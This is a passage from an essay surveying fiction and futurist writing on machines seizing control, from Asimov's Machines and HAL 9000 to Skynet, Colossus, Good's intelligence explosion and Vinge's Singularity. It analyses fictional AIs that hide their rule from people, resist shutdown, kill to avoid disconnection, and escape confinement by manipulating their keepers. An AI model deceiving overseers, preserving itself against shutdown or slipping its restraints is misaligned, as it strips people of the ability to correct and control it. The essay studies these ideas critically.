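Two details support Calvin against Byerley. The engineer insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that it had given him a different answer the first time. The iodine manufacturer's Machine allowed a more efficient plant to open in the same city and never warned him to modernise or merge. Byerley's theory that people ignored the Machines' advice explains neither case well. But a Machine that conceals its reasons would look much like one that makes mistakes, and Calvin admits that she is guessing from long experience.

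Calvin explains the Machines' motive by changing the First Law. Because the Machines work for everyone, she says, "a human being" becomes "humanity", so they may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. She never says that anyone decided to make this change. The new wording lets a Machine hurt a person slightly for the sake of a greater number, which the original wording rules out.

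The change also moves self-preservation, which ranked last in the Three Laws, to the top. Economic disruption does humanity the most harm, and destroying the Machines would cause the most disruption, so the First Law now makes preserving themselves the Machines' first duty. They preserve themselves only for humanity's sake, but they would still have reason to resist being switched off.

The Machines also have a reason to keep their control secret, since people might feel unhappy and humiliated if they knew about it. Calvin doesn't know where the Machines are leading humanity. She suggests that the best society might be farming communities with fewer people, one enormous city, a rigid caste system or anarchy. Whichever it is, the Machines would move towards it without asking, because people resist change.

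Byerley protests that this means mankind has "lost its own say in its future". Calvin answers that it never had any, because climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood had always determined its future. When Byerley calls this horrible, she replies "Perhaps how wonderful!", because people can now avoid every conflict and only the Machines are inevitable.

Calvin conflates two kinds of powerlessness in her reply. A drought limits what people can do, but the Machines also predict people's attempts to resist them and defeat those attempts in advance. People could learn to build reservoirs against drought, and they might have learned to manage the economy in a similar way if they had understood the forces behind it. The Machines end that possibility by understanding those forces on people's behalf without explaining them. Her better argument is that the Machines prevent wars in a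 world with atomic weapons. Someone could accept the loss of self-government for that reason and still admit that people once had it.

### The Zeroth Law and the 2004 film

Asimov turned Calvin's version of the First Law into a separate rule in his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). The robot Daneel formulates a Zeroth Law, under which a robot may not harm humanity or, by failing to act, let humanity come to harm. This law outranks the other three, so a robot may break the First Law and injure or even kill a person if humanity's welfare requires it.

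The novel shows how hard such a rule is to apply. Another robot, Giskard, allows Earth to become slowly radioactive because he expects this to drive people out to settle the galaxy. He can't be certain that they will be better off, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. A robot can see whether a falling weight will hit a man, but to know whether a policy will benefit humanity, it needs a forecast of the distant future and a view of what a good future is, which Asimov's laws don't supply.

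Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004) uses the same inference in a different plot. VIKI, a robot manufacturer's central computer, sees that people fight wars and damage their planet, and concludes that she must protect humanity from itself. She sends household robots to confine people to their homes and kill those who resist. A detective and a robot that is free to disobey the Three Laws destroy her.

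The Machines and VIKI give the same reason for taking control, but the Machines govern through hidden adjustments to the economy and harm individuals as little as possible. An opponent of the Machines loses his factory and finds another job. VIKI rules by open force, so the audience does not have to weigh the benefits of machine rule against lost freedom. Open force also suits an action plot better than misleading production estimates would, and it may explain why people who know only the film think of the book as a warning about a robot uprising.

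### Reassuring and critical readings

*I, Robot* is partly a takeover story. The fan-written wiki TV Tropes, on its page *The Evitable Conflict*, calls the final story one of the few in which Asimov writes about robots taking over the world. EBSCO's reference entry on his robot stories says that the Machines rule Earth and make themselves indispensable. The Machines have taken over, but they bear humanity no malice and don't threaten it with extinction, and the book leaves open whether their rule is good. Cappelen and colleagues would probably count this as human survival, provided the Machines leave people meaningful choices in their own lives.

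Many readers find the book reassuring, and Asimov gave them good reason. A 1964 Kirkus review of a later collection, *The Rest of the Robots*, described his conception of robots as "anti-Frankenstein". The Aberystwyth page, drawing on the literary scholar Patricia Warrick, says he believed machines would make people more human by taking over degrading and repetitive work. It presents the laws as expressing his confidence that people can use technology responsibly. Googe (2017), in a master's thesis, notes that even after the Second World War he still believed technology could prevent conflict. That belief is clearest in "The Evitable Conflict", where a shared economic system ends war.

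The Michigan page goes further and traces all the evil in the stories to people who misuse robots or tamper with the laws. This fits "Little Lost Robot", in which officials weakened the First Law to keep a project moving, but not the story of the Machines, in which people lose control even though the Machines run exactly as their makers intended.

*Human Superiority and Control*, part of a LitCharts study guide, argues that the robots' complete control proves them superior to their makers, and that Asimov considered humans unwise enough to need such guardians. It attributes the line about mankind losing its say to Calvin, but in the book Byerley says it, as an objection. The error weakens the claim that Asimov endorsed machine rule, because he gave the two main characters opposing views and let neither win the argument.

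Calvin is also a biased witness. She tells a reporter at the start that robots are "a cleaner, better breed than we are", and in "Evidence" she says she likes them considerably better than human beings. She understands robots, so her opinion of the Machines carries weight, but it is less useful for judging how much people should value governing themselves. The European vice-co-ordinator, who is content with the arrangement, says Europe lives as Greece did under Rome, in peace and without glory, and calls the Greeks' condition "a sort of death, but it was restful".

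The criticism also covers how the robots are treated. They call people "Master", people call them "boy", and Calvin says that they would rebel if their makers had not built obedience into their brains. If she is right about their resentment, the First Law leaves them with the same grievance that led Čapek's robots to revolt, but unable to act on it.

Both the comfort and the menace of the stories depend on the robots obeying a law. Asimov could stipulate that the law works, that every robot has it, and that a brain without it is unstable. Real engineers would have to find a way to build it in. Vernor Vinge later objected that such rules would also make a mind less capable than its unrestricted competitors.

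## Guardians and exterminators in fiction after Asimov

Asimov's Machines govern well, as far as anyone in *I, Robot* can tell. Other writers gave machines similar power and imagined much worse results. Their stories differ in how the machine gets its power, what it wants and what happens to people.

### Protection without consent

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, the magazine that printed most of Asimov's robot stories. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A rival agency opens, staffed entirely by small black robots called humanoids. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm", and a single great brain on a distant planet controls them all.

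The humanoids take over by doing business. They offer every household a free trial, then ask people to sign over their property in return for service. By the end of the next day, one of Underhill's salesmen has quit because his humanoid told him he didn't need to work. The bank has refused Underhill another loan, and the trucking company that brings his stock has signed itself over to the humanoids. When he runs a red light, a humanoid police officer stops him and explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings. Underhill refuses to sign, but a humanoid tells him he has no choice, because human enterprise is no longer necessary.

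Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. A physical force he discovered had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he built machines to protect people and made sure nobody could misuse them. He and Underhill try to destroy the central brain and fail. The humanoids then operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up happy, with no memory of his earlier life. Underhill goes home and sits with folded hands, because there is nothing left for him to do.

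Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an online review, points out that the Prime Directive imposes the same basic duties as Asimov's Three Laws. But the humanoids take the duty to protect much further. Asimov's Machines hide their power so that people won't be unhappy about it, whereas the humanoids operate on people's brains to remove their unhappiness.

Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* uses the story to show how science fiction writers comment on one another's work. Williamson gave a different starting point. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), he recalls an unfinished story about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand radiation and extreme temperatures. It made him think about how inferior people are to machines in many ways, and he wrote in his notes that the perfect machine would be perfectly destructive.

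Williamson continued the idea in a novel, *The Humanoids*. He first planned to end it from the viewpoint of people whom the humanoids had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. His editor, John W. Campbell, suggested that people might develop psychic powers instead. The published ending was so ambiguous that, by Williamson's account, no two of about 50 newspaper reviewers read it the same way. His original plan raises a problem for any defence of benevolent machine rule, because if the rulers can alter people's minds, contentment is no longer evidence that the rule is good.

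In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist and former naval commander D. F. Jones, the guardian is a computer that nobody can enter or switch off, and the American government gives it control of the country's nuclear arsenal. A University of Sydney blog review, *Colossus (1970)* (2022), places Joseph Sargent's 1970 film of the novel after *Dr Strangelove* (1964), which had shown how easily a nuclear war might start by accident. Colossus is supposed to be free of the emotion, madness and stupidity of its human masters, and it is programmed to prevent war.

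In the film, Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and demands to be connected to it. When the two governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile, and the leaders give in too late to stop the one aimed at the Soviet Union. Technicians later secretly try to disable the warheads, so Colossus detonates two missiles in their silos. It then offers people a choice between peace under its rule and death.

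In the film *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, the computer's orders explain most of what it does. Colossus must prevent war, and people with missiles start wars, so it has a reason to control those people and stop them from disarming it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes a computer that develops ambitions of its own. That description better fits the end of the film, where Colossus plans to enlarge itself and predicts that people will come to love it.

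Colossus also argues that people will lose only their pride, and that being ruled by a machine is no worse than being ruled by other humans. Susan Calvin made a similar case for the Machines. One reply is that people can overthrow a human ruler, or at least outlive him, but they can do neither with Colossus.

### A machine that hates

In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, the Soviet Union and China build supercomputers to run a third world war. The computers link up and become one conscious mind, AM, which kills everyone except five people. It makes these five practically immortal so that it can torture them.

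The narrator, Ted, explains that AM wants revenge because people gave it a mind but left it trapped, unable to wander or use its creativity. AM can't revive the dead, so Ted seizes a chance to end the other four captives' suffering by bringing about their deaths. AM then turns him into a shapeless creature that cannot harm itself.

AM's hatred leads to a fate worse than extinction. A machine that merely wanted people out of its way would have no reason to keep five of them alive. But Ellison has to assume that a computer would resent confinement as a human prisoner does, and being good at planning wars would not make it feel that way. The assumption is anthropomorphic, because it attributes a human feeling to something that may not have it. Calvin's belief that robots must resent their inferior masters had the same weakness.

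### Conflicting and literal instructions

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), controls a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter, including its doors and life support. HAL has no wish to rule anyone. After it reports a fault in a part that turns out to work perfectly, the two waking astronauts discuss disconnecting it, and HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them outside the ship and the three crew members in hibernation, but the survivor, Dave Bowman, gets back in through an emergency airlock and disconnects it.

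The film never explains outright why HAL goes wrong. After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recorded message reveals that HAL knew the mission's secret purpose and that Bowman did not. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, explains HAL's behavior in his novel of the same name. HAL's makers designed it to convey information truthfully, and its superiors then ordered it to hide the truth from the crew. The strain caused HAL to make errors, and when these led to the threat of disconnection, it killed to protect itself and the mission.

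HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, faces conflicting instructions, as the robot Speedy does in Asimov's "Runaround". The First Law still makes Speedy rescue a human in danger. HAL has no such rule, so nothing requires him to put the crew's lives before the mission.

John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983) is about a computer that follows an instruction too literally. It opens with a drill in which many American missile officers, who believe the attack is real, refuse to turn their launch keys, so officials replace the officers with a computer that runs simulated wars. A teenager, David Lightman, breaks into the computer while looking for video games and chooses one called Global Thermonuclear War.

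The computer doesn't distinguish the game from reality, so it keeps playing after Lightman disconnects and tries to work out the launch codes for real missiles. Lightman gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game ends in a draw. It then runs through its war plans, finds that nobody wins any of them, and stops. Learning this makes the computer safe, since it had nearly destroyed the world out of ignorance.

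### Extermination and captivity

The most famous exterminator is Skynet, a network of defence computers in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984). A soldier from the future explains that the American military trusted Skynet to run everything. When it became intelligent, it "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", so it started a nuclear war and its machines hunted the survivors. People eventually defeated it, and as a last resort it sent a robot back to 1984 to kill their leader's mother before he was born.

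The first film does not explain why Skynet would feel threatened by its own side. In the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down. This gives Skynet a clearer motive than in the first film, and the same one as HAL. It fires missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America, so it relies on a human system of retaliation to do much of the killing.

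In *The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, machines have won a war against humans and keep most people in pods. A simulation of the late twentieth century occupies the captives' minds while the machines draw energy from their bodies. The rebel leader Morpheus says that nobody knows which side struck first, but that humans darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines keep humans alive because they are useful, as in Butler's letter, though Butler expected the domesticated humans to know who their masters were.

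The energy plan makes little physical sense, because a human body gives out no more energy than it takes in as food. The machines would get more energy by burning the food. Unless they had some other use for people, they would have no reason to keep them alive, so the film's case for captivity rather than extinction depends on a mistake about physics.

The simulation also raises the question of whether people would accept benevolent rule. One of the machines' agents says the first version was a perfect world, but people's minds rejected it. Cypher, a rebel who knows the truth, asks the machines to put him back into the simulation and erase his memory. Unlike Sledge, he chooses this, though he betrays his companions to get it.

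### Superior machines that do not rule

William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) came out in the same year as *The Terminator*. In the novel, a police force named after Alan Turing watches for AIs that try to exceed legal limits on their intelligence. One AI, Wintermute, wants to join with another, Neuromancer, because their designer built that drive into it. Wintermute hires criminals, including a hacker called Case, to remove the locks that restrain it, and it kills the Turing agents who arrest Case.

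The plan works, and the two become a mind far greater than any human's. When Case asks whether it runs the world now, it says that things aren't different. It has found another mind of its own kind near Alpha Centauri and seems more interested in talking to it. Gibson's AI has superior intelligence, a goal of its own and the ability to overcome human resistance, but ruling people would not help it reach that goal. Its indifference doesn't make it safe, since it killed the Turing agents, but it stops killing when people are no longer in its way.

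The computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) is friendlier. The authorities on the Moon keep giving it more jobs and hardware until it becomes conscious. It then helps the colonists win independence from Earth but falls silent near the end of the war, so Heinlein doesn't have to say what a free society would do with such a powerful friend.

### Means, motives and outcomes

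| Work | How the machine gets power | What it wants | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | People sign over their property in return for service | To keep people safe and happy | They live in comfort with nothing to do |
| *Colossus* (1966, filmed 1970) | The government gives it control of nuclear missiles | To prevent war | They obey under threat of nuclear attack |
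| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Governments build it to run a world war | Revenge | All but five die, and it tortures those five |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Mission planners put it in charge of a spacecraft | To complete the mission and avoid disconnection | Four of the five crew die |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Officials replace missile officers with it | To win a game | They survive, because it learns that nobody can win |
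| *The Terminator* (1984) | The military puts it in charge of defence | To remove a threat to itself | Most die, but the survivors defeat it |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | It wins a war whose origin is unclear | Energy | They live as captives in a simulation |
| *Neuromancer* (1984) | It hires people to remove its restraints | To join with another AI | A few die, and the rest live as before |

In the first six works, people hand over most of the power themselves, for sensible reasons such as comfort, speed or distrust of human judgement under pressure. Once Colossus has the missiles, it needs only enough intelligence to make a threat and notice sabotage. A human dictator with sole control of the missiles could make the same demands.

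Superior ability matters more in "With Folded Hands", because people would not sign away their property for worse service. Wintermute also depends on superior ability, since it starts with little lawful power and has to manipulate people to get more. The computer in *WarGames* has no general superiority over people.

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, also trace the trouble partly to the people in charge. They sort failures by consequences, human intent, preventability and the project stage at which they arose. They class the disasters in the *Terminator* series and in *Colossus* as partly negligent, meaning that people could have foreseen them. They trace both to the concept stage, when somebody should have asked whether the project was a good idea, and rate both as preventable only with great difficulty.

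Scott and Yampolskiy admit that such judgements are partly subjective, and one of theirs looks wrong. They list mental, emotional, social and cultural harm for *Colossus* but not physical harm, even though the computer kills people with nuclear weapons.

### The Cold War setting

Čapek's robots needed millions of bodies to defeat humanity, but nuclear command systems let storytellers imagine a stationary computer that could threaten everyone with missiles. The Cold War also gave fictional governments a reason to trust such a computer, because an attack might leave people only minutes to respond.

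The connection is explicit in Jones's *Colossus*, Ellison's story, *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, where the machines are military computers. An essay on the film of *Colossus* interprets its two computers as children who rebel against their parents and solve the problems of the Cold War on their own terms. It adds that viewers have to accept that both superpowers irrevocably gave up control of their missiles. This is a premise of the plot, not evidence of how real command systems worked.

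There is less evidence of what the writers themselves were thinking. *The Triumph of Prophecy* (Berger, 1976) describes how the bombing of Hiroshima left science fiction writers in an ambivalent position. The bombing made them look like prophets and brought many of them money and attention. The paper is about the profession as a whole, so it can't explain why any one author wrote about a machine that takes control.

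Williamson is a better witness, but his testimony is mixed. He told McCaffery that he wrote "With Folded Hands" just after the war, when the atomic bomb had cast a shadow over science fiction, and that he feared inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous. But he traced the story's emotional force to his first three years, on a remote Mexican ranch where his mother feared scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers. She kept him too long in a crib he called "a psychological prison". He recognised this influence only much later, and was speaking about four decades after writing the story.

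Čapek wrote about robots exterminating humanity 25 years before Hiroshima, so the fear of extermination by machines cannot have begun with the atomic bomb. The bomb more plausibly changed how fictional machines take power. *The Matrix*, made after the Cold War, fits that explanation, since its machines control people through a computer simulation. *2001* fits less well, because Kubrick made it at the height of the nuclear arms race and HAL controls no missiles.

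## Futurist essays by Good, Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy

Colossus and HAL are fictional, but from about 1960 scientists and engineers began to forecast similar events for the real world. Journalists were already describing computers in terms of old stories. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, a feature for the business magazine *Fortune*, Burck (1964) connected the computer with Frankenstein's creature, the androids of science fiction magazines and an age-old fear that devices might overwhelm their makers.

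John W. Campbell had written about self-improving machines in the 1930s. The forecasters added reasons to expect such machines, dates for their arrival and, later, measurements of growing computer power. The dates matter because they allow a forecast to be proved wrong.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) suggested that people could use a sufficiently good machine to design a better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer have to work. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation. He thought the important thing was to give them the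 aim of serving human beings.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with a baby's intelligence to cost many times more, and one with the intelligence of the baby Newton to cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

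He also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to confer by satellite and join together, which might lead to world government. In *Colossus*, published four years later, an American and a Soviet computer join together and impose a dictatorship.

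Good's best-known essay on the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, most likely with vast artificial neural circuitry.

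Good's definition guarantees that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can, but not that each new machine would improve on the last by as much or as quickly. His proviso is also circular. People would be relying on the machine's advice about how to control it before they could control it, and a machine that wasn't docile could give bad advice.

Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage about the last invention almost always leave this sentence out. The writer James Barrat found an autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good had come to suspect that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

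Good also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, so the forecasters influenced fiction as well as the other way round.

### Two kinds of growth

Good's argument leaves open how fast the machines would improve, and the answer depends heavily on one assumption. Let x be a machine's ability, with a starting value of 1, and let t be the time in years. If ability grows in proportion to itself, at a rate of 0.1 a year, then

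dx/dt = 0.1x, so x = e^(0.1t).

This is exponential growth, like compound interest. If ability grows in proportion to its own square, then

dx/dt = 0.1x², so x = 1/(1 − 0.1t).

In the exponential case, the machine improves by the same percentage each year, but in the squared case the percentage rises with ability, because a better machine is also better at making improvements. It is 10 per cent a year when ability is 1 and 20 per cent when ability is 2.

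| Year | Growth proportional to ability | Growth proportional to its square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.7 | Infinite |

Under exponential growth, ability doubles about every seven years indefinitely. Under squared growth, the first doubling takes five years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

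The equations illustrate the idea but provide no evidence for it, because the rate and the square are both arbitrary. The squared equation must also stop being true before year 10, since no machine can have infinite ability. Mathematicians call a point where a formula breaks down in this way a singularity.

Nick Bostrom later used the intelligence explosion in his argument that superintelligence could take control.

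### Vinge's fiction

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. He later tried to write about a human with similar powers, and recalled that Campbell rejected the story by letter, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. A writer can't show the thoughts of someone much more intelligent than himself.

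In Vinge's *True Names* (1981), hackers meet in a shared virtual world under false names. One of them, the Mailman, answers messages only after long delays and is secretly taking control of the world's computer systems. It turns out to be a government security program that its makers forgot to shut down, and it answers late because it needs time to imitate a person. To defeat it, two hackers take over much of the world's computing power, and their minds briefly grow far beyond the human range. The story presents both the AI and the enhanced people as dangerous.

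Vinge introduced the Singularity in a column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling" at the subject.

His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) does not show the event. The characters have travelled into the future inside sealed fields where time stands still. Those who come out after the twenty-third century find that everyone else has disappeared, and some 50 million years later about 300 people are trying to restart civilisation. With no witnesses among them, they argue about whether an enemy destroyed humanity or whether people turned into something greater.

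### The Singularity essay

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned the missing event of his novel into a forecast. He presented the essay at a symposium that the American space agency NASA co-sponsored. In its abstract he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He gave four ways in which it might happen:

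- Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may wake up as a superhuman being.
- People may become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human brain.

All but the biological route depend on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. Vinge based his date mainly on that trend. He knew that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

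The estimates behind this range were very uncertain. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers had at least a thousandth of the human brain's computing power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, making up a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years. Making up a factor of ten billion takes about 66, so computers would match the brain in the late 2050s.

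Vinge explains the effect of superhuman intelligence by comparing people with animals. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because they can test a change only by living or dying with it. People can imagine the results of an idea and reject it without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that runs such simulations at much higher speed might leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. It could also create still more intelligent machines in even less time, which is the assumption behind the squared equation.

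Vinge later explained that he chose the word "singularity" by analogy with its use in mathematics and physics. The mathematician John von Neumann had already applied it to technology in the 1950s, to describe a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. But von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, because people cannot use their present models of the world to predict what more intelligent beings will do.

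### Bans, confinement and built-in rules

Vinge argues that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Even if every government feared it, each advance in automation would bring such economic and military advantages that a country's ban would only let someone else get there first.

Vinge overstates his case when he says that a ban on AI research "merely assures" that others will succeed first, since even an imperfect ban might delay them. The history of biological weapons offers evidence both for and against his view. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning such weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing. A ban on AI research might be harder to keep, because the research also produces profitable goods.

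Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had suggested confining a superhuman machine and examining its results before using them. Vinge replies by asking readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years the prisoner could think of "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

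This assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, which is a claim about the machine's goals, not its speed. Time to think also can't fully replace information. A prisoner who knows little about the guards may not work out how to fool them, and the guards could refuse any advice they don't understand, though they would then get little benefit from the prisoner. Asimov's Machines gained their power through advice that people followed without understanding it.

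Vinge also considers building rules like Asimov's into a machine's mind. He calls a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities a wonderful dream, but thinks that any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than one without them. Competition between people would therefore favour the more dangerous machines.

Vinge gives no evidence for this trade-off, and safety doesn't always put a product at a disadvantage. Few people would choose a faster lift that sometimes fell. His point is stronger when the buyer gets the benefit and others share the risk. An army might accept a small chance of worldwide disaster for a large chance of winning a war.

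### Extinction and other outcomes

Vinge considers the physical extinction of the human race possible, but he thinks it may not be the most frightening outcome. He asks the reader to think of the different ways people relate to animals. Superhuman beings might still use minds of roughly human ability, for instance to run small devices or do routine work inside larger minds. Some of these minds might be the closest thing left to humanity, very like people but with a single-minded devotion to their task that would put them in a mental hospital today.

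Butler had also compared people with domestic animals, but he expected the machines to treat people well because they would need them. Vinge's machines could manufacture whatever minds they needed. Vinge mentions Good's proposed rule to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He likes the rule but finds it hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it, since its inferiors could not reward or punish it.

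Vinge took a more hopeful view in an essay for a British science fiction convention in 1996, which he attached to a set of replies to critics. He doubts that the comparison with animals is right. Bacteria exchange genes, so the losers of a competition often contribute to later solutions, and a failed company's knowledge can survive in other companies. If minds could merge and divide as easily, competition among them might not be a matter of life and death. But he says the Post-Human world would still be frightening, because nobody in it would have a lasting self.

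### Amplifying human intelligence

Besides artificial intelligence, Vinge described a route to superhuman intelligence that he called "intelligence amplification", which meant using computers and networks to extend human minds. He thought this was much easier than building a mind from nothing. He believed that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

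*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly different version of the essay, suggests projects including human-computer teams at chess tournaments, computer systems that make a group more effective than its members, and direct links to the brain. Vinge expects the Internet to advance fastest.

This path sounds gentler because people would take part in the change. Vinge hoped to show that it was also safer, but admits that he failed. Amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Evolution has made people regard competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be much kinder.

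Chess players have since tested one of his suggestions, that people and computers play as teams. Garry Kasparov played a match in 1998 in which both players could consult computers, and in a 2005 tournament two amateurs with three computers beat stronger players who also had machines. But as chess programs improved, the human partner added less and less. Science and politics are much more complex than chess, so people may remain useful in them for longer, but the result suggests that partnership may be only a stage on the way to machines that don't need human partners.

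Vinge also describes the best outcome he can imagine. People would become their own successors and could live as long as the universe lasts, and anyone who preferred to stay unchanged would be safe. But he thinks that even then a mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing might eventually feel little connection with the person it had been.

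### The published comments on Vinge

The economist Robin Hanson arranged a public discussion of these ideas in 1998. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Good and Moravec were invited but did not contribute. In his replies, Vinge observed that most critics he had met doubted whether machines could equal people at all, whereas the commentators mainly disputed his claim that superhuman beings would be unknowable. The discussion is therefore more useful for judging what would follow from superhuman intelligence than whether anyone can create it.

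One dispute was about whether faster computers would speed up progress. In emails among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson pointed out that human progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although brains had not become faster, and that computers had become much faster over the past century with little effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, answered that computers might still do too small a share of the world's thinking to make a difference. Hanson replied that the economy might double only every two years even if computers came to dominate it, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. Doubling every two years would still mean growth of about 41 per cent a year, far faster than any large economy has sustained.

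The philosopher Max More doubted that human-level machines would quickly lead to much more intelligent ones, or that the world would change within days or weeks if they did. He argued that fast thinkers would still need money, other people's cooperation, and time for experiments to finish. He expected a surge of progress instead of a singularity.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, objected that a "resistive term", such as breakdowns or shortages, can stop any quantity from becoming infinite. In the squared equation, for example, subtracting 0.001x³ from the rate of growth makes ability level off at 100. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite. But the danger doesn't depend on infinite growth, because a machine a hundred times as capable as its makers might still be able to overpower them.

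The other main dispute was about whether people could predict the future after the Singularity. Finney noted that many insects deal successfully with people without knowing what people are thinking. Butterflies keep away from large animals, and fleas and cockroaches live off human society. In the same way, people might predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that affect them without understanding the rest. Bostrom added that if the future after the Singularity were completely unpredictable, people would have no reason to prefer one way of bringing the Singularity about over another.

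Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but conceded that he found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. He could hardly avoid this concession, because he had argued that some ways of reaching the Singularity were safer than others. He hoped for a slow transition, which he thought would be "ever so much safer", but expected a very fast one. He thought a rapid breakthrough during an arms race might cause human extinction, because each side would take increasing risks if it believed that being first meant final victory.

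The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superhuman machines would dominate people. Humans are more intelligent than bacteria, but bacteria still flourish because the two mostly don't compete for the same things. Vinge agreed that the most capable machines might prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, but he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain on Earth.

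Vinge accepted that he might be wrong about the Singularity. He proposed, half in jest, that the best possible software performance might increase only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of performance, so exponential growth in hardware would bring only steady growth in what computers can do. When he ranked the possibilities in September 1998, he put a very fast transition first and no Singularity second.

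He also suggested a sign that the Singularity was coming, though he described this idea as especially speculative. Progress would probably stall if engineers went on writing large systems line by line, but the Singularity was probably coming if they began to use unpredictable methods closer to biology. Engineers now train the most capable AI systems on data instead of writing out all their behaviour, which is the sign he had in mind.

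Hanson ended up dissatisfied, concluding that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge was unwilling to defend his opinions about timing and speed. This is partly fair. Vinge's core claims in 1998 were only that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress and that its consequences would be harder to understand than those of earlier advances. The dramatic parts of his 1993 forecast require much more than these two claims.

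### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec had already decided that people should welcome robots as their successors. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. He estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with image-processing programs, then scaling up to the whole brain. The result was about ten trillion calculations a second, which he expected a supercomputer to reach by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

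Moravec regards the machines as humanity's children because they will inherit its culture and knowledge, though not its genes. People will benefit from their work for a time, but eventually the machines will leave to seek their fortunes while humans, their aged parents, "silently fade away". He doesn't consider this a great loss, because the machines will be able to remember almost everything about the people who came before them.

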